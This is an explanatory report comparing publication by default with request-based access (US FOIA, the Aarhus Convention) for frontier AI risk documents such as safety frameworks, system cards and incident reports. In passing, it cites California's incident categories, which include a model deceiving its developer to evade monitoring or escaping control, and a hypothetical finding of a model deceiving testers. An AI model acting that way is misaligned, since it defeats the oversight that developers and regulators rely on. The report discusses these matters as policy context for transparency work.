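# Access to frontier AI risk documents on request, compared with publication by default

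## The documents, who holds them, and two ways of opening them

Companies that build the most capable AI models, often called frontier models, keep written records of the dangers those models pose. The records cover the harms a company tested for, the results, the safeguards it put in place and the incidents that happened anyway. Governments that test models keep their own records. The term "risk document" covers all of these.

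The public can get a risk document in two ways. Under proactive publication, the organization that has the document (its holder) releases it to everyone without being asked, either because a law requires it or by choice. Under request-based access, the holder releases the document only if someone asks for it and the holder or an authority agrees. Lawmakers have long relied on requests for access to government files, environmental data and information on chemical hazards, and some AI rules now do the same. Whether a right to request documents can replace publication depends on what the documents contain, who holds them, and how requests are handled.

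### Five kinds of document

A safety framework is a developer's standing document on which dangers it tests for and what it will do at each level of danger. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, sets out its framework in the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). The policy's core is a table of capability thresholds, such as the point at which a model could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons. For each threshold, the table lists the safeguards the company plans for itself and the stricter ones it recommends for the whole industry, which it does not promise to follow alone. California's law on frontier AI (AGORA's unofficial copy, *California SB 53*, 2025) defines a framework as "protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks". Under the law, a risk is catastrophic if a model could materially contribute, in a single incident,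 to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or to over $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also be of a listed kind, such as expert-level help with a weapon or a model's escape from its developer's control. A framework describes the developer's method and does not report any particular model's results.

A model report covers one model's tests, risks and safeguards. The public version is usually called a system card, while the EU version goes to the AI Office, the European Commission's body for AI rules. Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 includes results from a series of hacking tests. It also rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (a model pursuing ends its developer did not intend) as low, up from the company's earlier rating of very low. California's version, the transparency report, contains a short list of basic facts such as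 release date and intended uses. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must add summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, but the full assessments are separate documents that can stay inside the company.

Developers normally publish a system card when they release a model. But a developer may use a model internally for months before release, or never release it, and a third kind of document, the risk report on internal use, covers this period. Anthropic's policy provides for a risk report every three to six months, whether or not a new model has come out. The report covers all the company's public models and any internal models whose risks go significantly beyond those in earlier reports, including at a minimum any model used for large-scale, fully autonomous research. It gives the evidence on each model's capabilities and behaviour, the safeguards, the remaining risk,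 and the company's reasons for thinking the benefits justify that risk. It can therefore describe models that someone who read only system cards would not know about. For example, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), the August 2026 report discusses an internal model that appears more powerful than the company's best public one and that the company does not plan to release.

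The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, distinguishes incident reporting from looser exchanges of safety information. Its *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* defines incident reporting as formally notifying a government body that a qualifying incident has occurred. The information goes only from company to authority, usually under a legal duty. In California, qualifying events include a loss of control over a model that causes death or injury. They also include a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, if this happens outside a test built to provoke it and materially raises catastrophic risk. The state's prescribed form is brief, covering the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short plain statement of the event, and whether internal use was involved.

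Incident reports to an authority are meant for officials, so *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) treats public-facing disclosure and adverse event reporting as two separate tools. A company can still publish its own account of an incident. A letter to Anthropic from the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US House of Representatives, cites one such account, which covers three real-world incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. That account and a report to an authority may describe the same event in quite different detail.

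The last kind is a government tester's evaluation. In the United States the tester is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. CAISI tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and published an estimate that it was about eight months behind the frontier. A later 21-page CAISI assessment of another Chinese model, GLM-5.2, combines a judgement of the model's capabilities with the developer's reported results and facts about the developer's finances. Anyone can download these two models, so CAISI did not need their developers' help. To evaluate an unreleased model, a tester would need the developer to grant access, and the evaluation would probably contain information the developer regards as secret.

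### Why the holder matters

The five kinds of document end up in different hands. The table uses California's law and Anthropic's policy as its examples for company documents.

| Document | Who has the full text | What a public body receives |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | The developer | The published version |
| Model report | The developer | The published version |
| Risk report on internal use | The developer, its staff and some outside reviewers | A summary of the assessment |
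| Incident report | The developer and the state | The report itself |
| Government evaluation | The government tester | The full text, as its author |

The right-hand column matters most to anyone who wants to use a freedom-of-information law, because such laws typically apply to public bodies. The US Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) covers agencies of the federal executive branch. *Procedural Requirements*, a chapter of the Department of Justice's guide to the Act, cites court rulings that the Act does not cover private corporations, Congress, the courts or state governments. Even a private body that depends on government grants is outside the Act unless officials supervise it in detail and virtually from day to day. A developer can therefore ignore a FOIA request.

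The same developer's document can be requested under the Act once an agency has it. In *Department of Justice v. Tax Analysts* (1989), the requester wanted court decisions that the Department had received while litigating tax cases. The Act does not cover courts, but the U.S. Supreme Court ordered the Department to make its copies available. Under the resulting test, an agency must have created or obtained the record and must control it when the request arrives. In an earlier case, *Forsham v. Harris* (1980), a private group had produced research data with federal grants, and the agency had never obtained the data. The Court held that the Act did not apply, even though the agency could have obtained the data.

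Control is often the harder part to establish. According to the Department of Justice, the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. considers four factors: whether the document's creator meant to give up control, whether the agency can use and dispose of the document as it likes, how far its staff have read or relied on it, and how far the agency has absorbed it into its own files. If a developer shows officials a risk report on the developer's own computers and leaves no copy, the officials have read it, but the other factors weigh against agency control, and a requester would probably lose. The requester also cannot make the agency obtain a copy, since an agency need not create a record or collect information it lacks, as the House Oversight Democrats point out.

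Under laws of this type, people can obtain a document only if the government holds it, and even then officials may withhold all or part of it under legal grounds called exemptions. A legislature can also exclude whole categories of documents from the law, as California did with incident reports and internal-use summaries. Other request-based rules apply directly to the company, so the government doesn't need to hold the document already. The EU AI Act, for example, requires developers to give model documentation to authorities that ask for it.

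### Mixed forms

A single law can provide for both routes. FOIA requires agencies to publish some records in the government's official journal, post others online, and release the rest on request. The Department of Justice's *Proactive Disclosure of Non-Exempt Agency Information* explains that the Act's nine exemptions apply to all of these. An agency may therefore black out the same passages whether it posts a document unasked or releases it on request. The choice of route determines who has to act first, but it does not by itself determine how much the public gets to read.

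Several arrangements fall between full publication and a bare right to ask, and AI developers already use some of them. The most common is publication with redactions, in which the holder removes passages before release. State laws in California and New York build on it. Anthropic's policy lists four main grounds for a redaction: legal obligations, proprietary information, public safety and personal privacy. The company commits to disclosing that each redaction exists, which gives outsiders something to ask about. It also aims to give a brief reason, though it warns that many reasons will be very general. The contents page of its February 2026 risk report has an entry that reads only "[Appendix redacted]". Redactions can also remove an entire subject. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the company cut its account of one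 incident completely from the August report. Anthropic published comments from its own model, Claude, objecting that a more abstract version could have been included.

Developers can also give access to a defined group. Anthropic gives the complete text of its risk reports to at least 200 employees. It also plans to show outside reviewers a nearly complete text, under a duty of confidentiality, and to let them publish their opinion of the report and the redactions. Its policy requires such a review when a report covers a model above the company's threshold for automated AI research and the redactions keep readers from judging the conclusions for themselves. The company must also arrange a review, public or private, if its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body that approves the choice of reviewers, requests one. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* is an example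 of this arrangement. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, had a version of the February report with five passages missing from the public version, and it tried to indicate where its conclusions rested on evidence that readers could not see.

Two academic papers deal with the membership of such groups. *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?* (Belfield, 2025) starts from a promise that sixteen companies made at a summit in Seoul in 2024 to be transparent in public, within limits, and to share more detail with "trusted actors" such as their home governments. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes sorting information by recipient. Governments, independent experts and other developers would all see information on risks and safeguards, but only governments would see the details of how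 a company trains its models. A developer would have to contribute information to receive any. Both schemes limit access to readers chosen beforehand, whereas anyone may in principle use a right to request.

The third arrangement is supervised reading, in which a person may read the document in a set place but sometimes may not take a copy away. US agencies kept paper records in public "reading rooms" in government buildings, where visitors could also make copies, until websites replaced the rooms. Supervised reading makes a document available but reduces the number of people who will see it. The nearest equivalent for AI risk documents is confidential outside review, in which the reviewer may comment on the text but not pass on the secret parts.

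### From the request to the reader

To request a document, a person must first know that it exists. FOIA requires a written request that reasonably describes the records. Under the standard in the Department of Justice's training slides, the description must allow an employee who knows the subject to identify the records and find them with reasonable effort. This is easy when the document has a known title, but hard when it is an assessment of a model that nobody outside the company has heard of. Publication removes this difficulty if readers can find the right page.

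The holder then searches its files. A publisher does not need to search, because it can prepare the public text while writing the full one.

If the document came from a company, the agency consults that company before deciding whether to release it. Under the Commerce Department rule that would cover CAISI's files (eCFR, *Confidential commercial information*), the company is a "submitter", and the commercial or financial information it supplied may be exempt from release under FOIA. The company can object, but the agency decides. When a company publishes its own document, it alone decides what to remove, at least at first.

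The holder then releases the whole document, releases part of it, or refuses. Under a 2016 amendment to FOIA, an agency may withhold information only if the law forbids disclosure or if the agency reasonably foresees harm to an interest that an exemption protects. If the agency cannot release the whole document, it must consider releasing part of it. The corresponding step in publication by default is redaction.

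A requester who is unhappy with the answer can appeal within the agency, which must allow at least 90 days for this, and can later go to court. This is an advantage over publication, because the reader of a redacted system card has made no request and so has no refusal to appeal. That reader can complain in public, or hope that a regulator or an outside reviewer takes an interest.

Finally, the agency sends the released text to the person who asked, who may publish it, use it privately or do nothing with it. FOIA partly remedies this dependence on the requester by requiring agencies to post released records that have drawn, or will probably draw, further requests. The Department of Justice applies a "rule of three", which means one request plus two more that the agency has received or expects. A published document skips this stage because everyone can read it from the first day.

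### Three questions for comparing the routes

A right to request documents that belongs to everyone may in practice serve mainly people with time, legal help or a commercial motive. Who makes the requests affects which documents are released and where they go afterwards.

The second question is what the holder withholds. A fair comparison sets the document released on request against the version the holder would have published, including any redactions, rather than the complete text. What is withheld depends partly on the legal grounds, but much also depends on who applies them and whether anyone can check.

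The third is whether the result matches publication in content, timing and readership. Comparing the released text with the published one shows whether the content matches. Timing is especially important for AI because the documents go out of date quickly. Anthropic issues a risk report every three to six months, so a requester who waits a year for one will receive it after the company has issued two to four newer ones. Readership means how many people get the text and what kind of people they are. A request can match publication in content and timing and still leave the document with a single reader.

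## Freedom-of-information laws: who asks and what they get

US federal agencies received about 1.7 million requests under the Freedom of Information Act in fiscal 2025, which ended that September. Each agency must report annually on how it handled its requests, and researchers have studied who sends them. There is therefore plenty of evidence on how a right to request documents works in practice, although most of it concerns documents quite unlike an AI risk report.

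### How an agency handles a request

Under the US Freedom of Information Act, anyone may ask a federal agency for any record, for any reason. This includes companies and foreigners, and requesters pay only a small fraction of what their requests cost the government (Pozen and Schudson 2018, *Introduction*).

The agency has 20 working days to answer, or up to 30 in unusual circumstances, such as when it must consult another agency. Agencies sort requests into simple and complex tracks. A complex request typically involves a lot of material, searches in several places or several consultations. A requester with an urgent need can ask for faster treatment, and the agency has 10 calendar days to decide whether to grant it.

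Staff then check the records against the Act's nine exemptions. The table shows how often agencies cited each one, according to the Department of Justice's *2025 Annual FOIA Report Summary* (2026).

| Exemption | What it protects | Share of citations, fiscal 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Classified national security information | 0.21% |
| 2 | Internal personnel rules and practices | 0.11% |
| 3 | Information that another law keeps secret | 7.11% |
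| 4 | Trade secrets and confidential business information | 0.68% |
| 5 | Privileged government communications, such as drafts and legal advice | 6.03% |
| 6 | Personal privacy | 36.02% |
| 7 | Law-enforcement records, on six separate grounds | 49.82% |
| 8 | Reports on the supervision of banks | 0.02% |
| 9 | Geological information about wells | 0.01% |

Nearly all citations of Exemption 7 concern either the privacy of people named in the files or investigators' methods. Exemptions 1, 4 and 5 would probably matter most for an AI risk document, since parts of it might be classified, come from a company or consist of officials' drafts.

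Requesters who appealed a refusal within the agency waited an average of 94 days in fiscal 2025. They can also ask for mediation from the Office of Government Information Services (OGIS), an ombuds office in the National Archives that cannot order an agency to release anything. The next step is a lawsuit, in which the agency must justify its refusal and the judge is supposed to decide the matter afresh. Margaret Kwoka, a law professor, argues in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Returning FOIA to the Press* that this protection is weaker than it sounds, because few news organizations can pay for a lawsuit, cases can last for years, and courts give special weight to agencies' statements about national security. Suing can still help without a judgment. The top newsroom lawyer at the New York Times told Kwoka that he often sues over a delay just to make the agency respond.

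### Exemption 4 and company documents

Exemption 4 covers trade secrets, as well as privileged or confidential commercial or financial information that an agency obtained from a "person". That term includes companies but not the agency itself. The exemption could therefore protect test data that a developer gave to CAISI, the government's AI tester. It would generally not protect CAISI staff's own conclusions, unless those conclusions revealed the developer's data.

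The Act does not define "confidential". For decades many courts applied a test from a 1974 case, *National Parks*, under which a company usually had to show that release would probably substantially harm its competitive position. The Supreme Court rejected this test in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019). The Argus Leader, a newspaper in South Dakota, had asked the Department of Agriculture how much individual grocery stores took in through food stamps. According to the Food and Drug Law Institute's summary of the case, *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2020), the trial court found that release might do the stores some commercial harm but saw no evidence that the harm would be substantial. It ordered the Department to release the data.

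The Department decided not to appeal, and a trade association of grocery stores joined the case and appealed instead. The association lost in the appeals court but won six to three in the Supreme Court. The Court ruled that information is confidential at least where its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and gave it to the government under an assurance of privacy. The Court did not decide whether the assurance is always necessary. Justice Breyer, who dissented in part, would still have required a showing of genuine harm to the owner's business.

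Before the ruling, a requester could have argued that a finding about a model deceiving its testers, for example, was of little use to competitors. That argument no longer affects whether the finding is confidential. A developer that keeps its full risk report private and gives CAISI a copy under a promise of secrecy would seem to meet both of the Court's conditions. The exemption would not cover passages the developer had already published.

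The 2016 amendment to the Act partly restores the question of harm by requiring an agency to foresee harm from a release before it withholds information. It did not apply in *Argus Leader*, because the newspaper had made its request years earlier. For newer requests, courts have had to decide what kind of harm counts under Exemption 4. In *Seife v. FDA* (2022), the federal appeals court in New York held that the exemption protects the company's commercial or financial interests, so the agency has to explain how release would damage them. If the loss of secrecy were itself the harm, every release of a secret would meet the test, making it almost meaningless. The test does not apply where a law forbids disclosure, and agencies can also argue that the Trade Secrets Act is such a law, because it makes it a crime for officials to release many kinds of business information without authority.

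A requester cannot answer these arguments by saying that the information matters for public safety, because Exemption 4 has no public-interest override. Such a rule requires a document to be released despite an exemption when the public's interest in it outweighs the reasons for withholding it. Pozen and Schudson list nine countries that have one, including India, Mexico and the United Kingdom, and European law on environmental information also contains one.

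Companies can also sue to block a release, in what lawyers call a "reverse-FOIA" suit. An agency that plans to release business information over a company's objection must warn the company in advance, which leaves time to sue. In *Chrysler Corp. v. Brown* (1979), the Supreme Court held that FOIA's exemptions allow an agency to withhold information but do not require it to, so a company cannot use FOIA itself to block a release. It can, however, challenge the decision under the general law on agency conduct, usually by claiming that release would violate the Trade Secrets Act. An industry can also continue a case after the agency has given up, as happened in *Argus Leader*. The newspaper in that case had won in two courts but lost eight years after making its request.

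### Who files requests

Congress expected journalists to be the main users of the Act. *FOIA, Inc.* (Kwoka, 2016) examines who actually uses it, based on the logs in which agencies record each request and its sender. According to a review in the online law journal Jotwell, Kwoka sought fiscal 2013 logs from nearly two dozen agencies that had each reported more than 1,000 requests that year. Only six supplied complete, usable data.

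| Agency | Requests in the log | Share from commercial requesters |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Logistics Agency | 4,420 | 96% |
| Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) | 9,737 | 79% |
| Food and Drug Administration (FDA) | 10,167 | 75% |
| Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | 12,091 | 69% |
| National Institutes of Health | 1,198 | just over a third |
| Federal Trade Commission | 1,538 | about a third |

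Many of these requesters repeatedly asked for the same type of record. Consultants asked the EPA about pollution at particular addresses before property deals, and investment researchers asked the SEC whether it had investigated a company. Some businesses requested records in bulk to resell them. One sold a year's access to FDA inspection forms for $997, and another charged $1,800 a year for a database of defence procurement records. These records circulate beyond the first requester, but mainly among people in the industry who can afford a subscription.

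The drug company Merck filed 373 requests with the FDA in one year, and over 80% of them were about other people's requests, which can reveal what a rival or a journalist is looking into. Handling requests cost the FDA $33.6 million that year, and it collected about $330,000 in fees from commercial requesters.

The six agencies are not a random sample, and the logs are over a decade old. But the pattern at agencies that hold files on companies has persisted, at least at the FDA. Law Street Media's *Public Right, Private Privilege*, an analysis of requests from May 2024, again found that commercial organizations were the FDA's largest group of requesters.

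Kwoka estimates that journalists now make under 3% of federal requests. Official categories can overstate their share. For example, the SEC had classed 2,498 requests from a single reseller as news media requests, and only 309 others were in that category. The share also varies greatly by agency. The news media sent 30% of the requests to the Office of the Secretary of Defense and 12% of those to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (Kwoka 2022, *Testimony on Fees*).

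Less is known about researchers. Educational institutions sent 15% of the requests to the National Institutes of Health in Kwoka's data. Nonprofits and universities together made 12% of requests in a study cited by Americans for Prosperity, a conservative advocacy group. Yet nonprofits filed 56% of all FOIA lawsuits in 2018, by a federal judge's count. They seem to be much more willing, or better able, than other requesters to fight a refusal.

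The largest group of requesters is people who want their own files. More than 95% of requests to the Department of Homeland Security come from noncitizens seeking their immigration records, often because they face deportation or are applying for a visa. Kwoka estimated in 2022 that immigration files alone accounted for about 54% of federal requests. More than half the requests to the Bureau of Prisons are also personal, mostly for medical records.

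An office with files on AI developers would be much more like the FDA or the SEC than an immigration service. Rival developers, law firms and investors would probably be among its most frequent requesters, and some of them might never publish what they received.

### Answers and delays in fiscal 2025

Agencies received 1,707,197 requests in fiscal 2025, 13.7% more than the year before, and closed 1,635,055. At the end of the year, 339,671 requests had passed the legal deadline without an answer, a rise of 27%. Simple requests took 49 days on average, and a quarter of the complex ones took more than 100 days.

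Staff cuts have made matters worse. OGIS's *2026 Report for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) reports that full-time FOIA staff fell 16% across 25 large departments and agencies. Adam Marshall, a lawyer who has litigated requests for journalists, writes in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Pacing FOIA's Frontier* that simple requests to the Department of Education took an average of 171 days. He adds that many reporters now use the Act only for projects with distant deadlines, such as books.

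About half of the closed requests ended in a decision on whether to release records. Of these, agencies released the records in full in 18.9% of cases and in part in 74.8%, and refused entirely in 6.3%. The other half ended for procedural reasons, most often because the agency found no records. Full releases made up 9.5% of all closed requests. The Brechner Freedom of Information Project's *FOIA requests, denials, backlogs, delays, costs surge in FY 2024* puts this share at 12% for the previous year and 38% for 2010.

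These averages are a poor guide to how a request for an AI risk report would fare. Homeland Security receives 60% of all requests, so the national figures largely describe immigration files. Its citizenship and immigration agency has about 250 people processing requests, most of whom handle only immigration files and aren't trained to handle anything else. Kwoka found that agencies generally organize this work around their most common type of request, which speeds up routine requests but puts unusual ones at a disadvantage. A request for a model evaluation would be unusual almost anywhere, and the agency handling it would also have to notify the developer and perhaps consult an intelligence agency.

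The Commerce Department, which houses CAISI, averaged between 20 and 30 days on simple FOIA requests, much faster than the government as a whole. But that average is only a rough guide to how long a request for a risk report would take, because such a request would probably go on the complex track and the Department lost 26% of its full-time FOIA staff in a year.

The release rates are also hard to apply to frontier AI risk documents. The two main privacy grounds account for 61% of all exemption citations, while Exemptions 1 (classified national security information) and 4 (trade secrets and confidential commercial information) together account for 0.9%. The statistics count a release as partial whether an official blacked out one name in an immigration file or an agency removed every test result from a safety evaluation.

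FDA inspection forms are a closer comparison. They concern companies' safety problems and can contain confidential business information, yet the FDA released 93% of the requested forms in full in the year that Kwoka studied. However, inspectors write these forms, so they resemble a CAISI evaluation more than a developer's own report. The figure is some reason to expect that a government tester's findings could be released after review, but it is little evidence about the documents that a developer hands over.

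### Does a legal right get more answers than a polite question?

*Transparency at the Parish Pump*, by Worthy, John and Vannoni, reports a field experiment in England that measured the effect of a legal duty to answer. In June 2015, the researchers emailed 4,312 parish and town councils, the lowest level of English local government, and asked each for its organization chart, which could be as simple as a list of councillors and their roles. They randomly assigned half the councils to receive a request under the UK's Freedom of Information Act and the other half to receive an informal request that said it was not a legal one. Councils that shared a clerk got the same version.

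About 20% of the councils that received a legal request replied (438), compared with about 9% of those that received an informal one (199). The legal request also produced better answers. In the legal-request group, 7.8% of councils sent the chart without promising to publish it, compared with 2.8% in the informal group. The email also asked councils to publish the chart, which the law did not require. Only 1.6% of the legal-request group sent the chart and agreed to publish it or already had, but this was about five times the share in the informal group. FORRT's *Transparency at the Parish Pump*, an entry in a database of replications, records that another team reproduced the main result in 2019.

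A legal right roughly doubled the chance of a reply, but four out of five councils still did not reply, even though the document requested was harmless and easy to produce. Part-time clerks and wrong email addresses probably explain many of the missing replies, and the researchers sent no reminders. An AI developer or a federal agency has far more staff than a parish council, but also far more reason to resist a request.

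Worthy and colleagues also recorded what the councils had already put online, though their experiment did not compare requests with publication. UK law requires every council to have a publication scheme, a public list of the information it will release without being asked. Only 16% had one on their website, and 10% had posted an organization chart. A duty to publish evidently also needs someone to check compliance, since there is no requester to notice when nothing arrives.

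### Should publication replace requests?

The best-known case against relying on requests is *Freedom of Information Beyond the Freedom of Information Act* (2017), by the law professor David Pozen. He calls FOIA a "reactionary" form of transparency, because the government discloses information only when someone asks. Since the requester's purpose is irrelevant, the law directs officials' time towards people with money and a private motive. Kwoka's figures on commercial users support this part of the argument.

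Pozen also argues that the Act burdens the wrong agencies. Those that protect health, safety and the environment spend staff time on requests, avoid putting candid advice in writing, and look incompetent when they miss deadlines they lack the budget to meet. Security agencies escape much of this because they can classify documents and judges seldom overrule them. The Act does not cover private companies. Pozen concludes that it makes most government secrecy look legitimate while weakening the government's ability to regulate. His remedy, in a passage that the Federation of American Scientists quotes, involves "displacing FOIA requests as the lynchpin of transparency policy". Duties to publish without a request would largely replace them.

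Michael Schudson, Pozen's co-editor, disagrees, arguing that a law's value does not depend on who uses it most and that the public knowledge FOIA has produced plausibly outweighs its costs. In the same book, Seth Kreimer describes what news organizations and civil liberties groups learned through requests about the "war on terror" under President George W. Bush. The requests revealed abuses, and no agency would have put records of them on a list for publication. Nieman Lab, which covers journalism, similarly notes that officials' emails have repeatedly given reporters stories that led to reforms.

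Kreimer's examples weaken Pozen's claim about security agencies without refuting it, because requests can produce a number of important disclosures and still leave many secrets undisclosed. Kwoka, who reviewed Pozen's article for Jotwell, wrote that it would force a radical rethink of her defence of FOIA, but she was not ready to give up on requests. The Federation of American Scientists suggests keeping requests for information that the government is reluctant to disclose, but no longer relying on them as the foundation of open government.

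That division fits AI risk documents fairly well. Legislators can name a safety framework or a model report in advance and require its publication, but they cannot easily do the same for an official's email warning that a test was too weak, or for an evaluation that nobody outside the agency knows about. A request may be the only legal way to obtain such documents.

Publication can also create work for agencies, as officials told Kwoka for a follow-up, *Inside FOIA, Inc.* (2016). The EPA built an online tool that lets anyone look up its records on a property, aimed at a type of request that made up about 80% of the agency's total. The tool worked because staff did not have to review each record first. The FDA, by contrast, issued 10,000 to 12,000 inspection forms a year, and people requested only 25% to 35% of them. Publishing them all would have meant checking thousands of forms that nobody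 had asked for. This is a weak objection to publishing frontier AI risk reports, because each developer produces only a handful a year and many people want to read them. It could become more serious for incident reports if their number grew.

### Posting what others have asked for

FOIA's "rule of three" already requires agencies to publish some often-requested records. When an agency posts a record with parts removed, it must normally mark how much it removed. The Act's text on GovInfo makes an exception where the mark itself would harm an interest protected by the exemption used to justify the removal.

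FOIA requires agencies to post often-requested records and a few other categories of records. FOIA offices posted about 4.2 million such records in fiscal 2025, more than twice as many as the year before. The EPA alone accounted for 3.2 million. Twenty-five agencies, many of them small or with mostly personal requests, posted none.

The posting rule has an important gap for a series of risk reports. It applies to existing records but not future ones, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Affirmative Disclosures*. If three people requested a developer's February report from an agency, the agency would have to post whatever it released. The August report would be a new record, so unless the agency predicted further demand, the public would again depend on individual requests, each with its own delay.

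A simpler rule would be to publish every response to a request. The federal government tested this rule, called "release to all", in a six-month trial at seven agencies that began in 2015. Some journalists objected at once, because a reporter who spends months on a request loses the exclusive story if competitors receive the documents on the same day, and may not bother to file another request. The Benton Institute's *Journalists Want Transparency, But Not Right Away* reports that Lisette Garcia, a former journalist and open-government activist, thought news outlets seeking a delay were putting their scoops ahead of the public.

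In comments on the policy, the Project on Government Oversight (POGO 2016), a watchdog group, supported online posting by default but wanted requesters to be able to delay it by up to 30 days. The trial did not lead to a general duty to post, and the law still requires posting only for the categories described above. Any general duty would have to exclude the personal files that most requests seek.

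Release to all would give everyone access to documents that otherwise only the requester would see. For AI documents, a 30-day delay before the wider release would be a small drawback, and it would keep journalists interested in making requests. But release to all would not shorten the wait for the first answer, which could easily take a year if the developer contested the release. The report would then be outdated by the time anyone received it.

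## Environmental information in Europe: the Aarhus Convention

Europeans have a stronger right to environmental information than to most other government files. This right comes from the *Convention on Access to Information*, better known as the Aarhus Convention, which governments concluded in Aarhus, Denmark, in 1998. It took effect in 2001, and the EU and all 27 of its member states are parties. The treaty covers both requests for information and its publication, and it limits how far companies can use commercial secrecy to hide what they release into the environment.

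### Two routes in one treaty

Article 4 deals with requests. Anyone may ask a public authority for environmental information without giving a reason, whatever their nationality or place of residence. The authority must answer as soon as possible and within a month, or within two months if the material is extensive and complex. It may charge a reasonable amount. A requester who is refused or gets no answer can go to a court or another independent body. Where that body is a court, the country must also offer a quick review that costs little or nothing.

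Article 5 deals with publication. The Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Convention on Access to Information, Public Participation in Decision-Making* (2005), the UK's official copy of the treaty, lists all its duties. The main differences from Article 4 are as follows.

| | Article 4: requests | Article 5: publication |
|---|---|---|
| Who acts first | The requester | The authority |
| What the public gets | Copies of particular documents | Databases, pollution registers, policy documents and national reports on the state of the environment |
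| Deadline | One month, or two for large and complex requests | Immediately for an imminent threat; no more than three or four years between national reports |
| Grounds for withholding | A fixed list of exemptions | The same exemptions |

Article 5 also requires governments to set up compulsory systems that keep authorities informed about activities that could significantly affect the environment. The US Freedom of Information Act has no equivalent requirement.

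The duty to warn covers cases in which a request would be useless, because people might not know to ask, and those who did might wait a month for an answer. If there is an imminent threat to health or the environment, an authority must immediately give the people at risk any information it has that could help them prevent or limit the harm.

Most of the other publication duties are weaker. Hafen (2025) calls them loose and non-specific in a study for the European Environmental Bureau (EEB), a network of 190 environmental groups. For ordinary companies, the treaty only requires governments to encourage those with a significant environmental impact to inform the public about it.

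### What counts, and who must answer

The treaty defines environmental information as information in any format on three subjects. The first is the state of air, water, soil, landscape, living species and other elements of the environment. The second is anything likely to affect those elements, including substances, energy, noise, radiation, laws and plans, along with the economic analyses used in official decisions. The third is human health and safety, but only to the extent that the state of the environment, or something acting through it, affects them.

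Public authorities include government at every level and the EU's own institutions, but not courts or legislatures acting as such. A private company also qualifies if it performs public administrative functions under national law, or if it provides environmental public services under a public body's control. In *Fish Legal and Shirley* (2013), a case about English water companies, the EU's Court of Justice held that a company performs public administrative functions if national law gives it special powers that private parties do not normally have. Hafen adds that a privatized company might not be independent of the state if officials supervise it closely, for example by issuing orders and fines.

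An AI developer would rarely meet either condition, because it has no special public powers and selling access to a model is not a public service relating to the environment. A requester would therefore have to find an authority that holds the document, as under the US Act.

### Grounds for refusal and the emissions rule

An authority may refuse a request if it does not hold the information, if the request is manifestly unreasonable or too general, or if the material is unfinished or internal. It may also refuse if release would harm one of these interests:

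- the confidentiality of official proceedings
- international relations, defence or public security
- the course of justice
- commercial and industrial secrets that the law protects
- intellectual property
- personal data
- the interests of someone who supplied the information without a legal duty to do so and does not agree to its release
- the environment itself, as when a document shows where a rare species breeds

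The ground for refusal that protects voluntary suppliers of information would matter for AI, because developers often give government testers access to a model by agreement rather than under a legal duty.

The treaty permits but does not require these refusals. Authorities must interpret the grounds for refusal narrowly and take the public interest in disclosure into account. They must give reasons for a refusal and release whatever they can separate from the secret parts. According to the European Commission, a 2003 directive applies these rules to member states, while the Aarhus Regulation and the EU's general law on access to documents apply them to EU bodies. Unlike Exemption 4 of the US Act, the directive requires authorities to weigh the public interest against the reasons for secrecy in every case.

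Information on emissions is even harder to withhold. The treaty's clause on commercial secrecy still requires authorities to release such information if it matters for protecting the environment. The directive extends this principle to five of its eight grounds for refusal: official proceedings, commercial secrets, personal data, objections from people who supplied the information voluntarily, and protection of the environment. Authorities do not have to weigh these interests against disclosure, because the legislature has already decided that disclosure comes first.

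Under the directive, authorities can still refuse requests on grounds of security, the course of justice or intellectual property. At EU level, the intellectual property ground is also overridden, but the security ground is not.

### How the courts defined emissions

Because the emissions rule is so strong, companies and campaigners have fought over what it covers. The main cases concern pesticides. Manufacturers must submit safety studies to regulators before they can sell a pesticide, so regulators hold many documents that manufacturers would prefer to keep private.

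In 2011, Bijenstichting, a Dutch bee-protection association, asked the Dutch pesticide authority for 84 documents about products containing the insecticide imidacloprid. Bayer, which held many of the authorizations for these products, objected. The authority first refused the whole request, but after an appeal it agreed in 2013 to release 35 of the 84 documents, including laboratory studies on bees and measurements of residues in pollen and honey. Bayer and Bijenstichting both challenged this decision, and the Dutch court asked the EU's Court of Justice what "emissions" meant.

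Bayer, the German government and the European Commission wanted to limit the word "emissions" to pollution from industrial sites such as factories. The Court of Justice of the European Union rejected this reading in its *Judgment of the Court (Fifth Chamber) of 23 November 2016* (2016). It reasoned that the emissions rule didn't need to be read narrowly, because disclosure is the general rule and secrecy the exception. A farmer who sprays a field releases a substance into the environment, as a factory does.

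But the Court limited the rule to releases that actually happen or are foreseeable "under normal or realistic conditions of use", which excludes purely hypothetical ones. Putting a product on the market does not by itself make a release foreseeable, but a pesticide's release is foreseeable because releasing it is how people use it. The rule covers a study of the worst conditions that could realistically occur, but not a study of a dose far above the authorized maximum. The study's purpose is what matters, so whether the researchers worked in a field or a laboratory is not decisive.

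The Court also interpreted information about a release broadly, to include data on its long-term effects as well as its quantity, date and place. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release on this and a related case, *When a person requests access to environmental documents* (2016), the public is also entitled to information that lets it check whether the official assessment of emissions was correct. Under this principle, a regulator cannot publish only its conclusion and treat the evidence as a trade secret.

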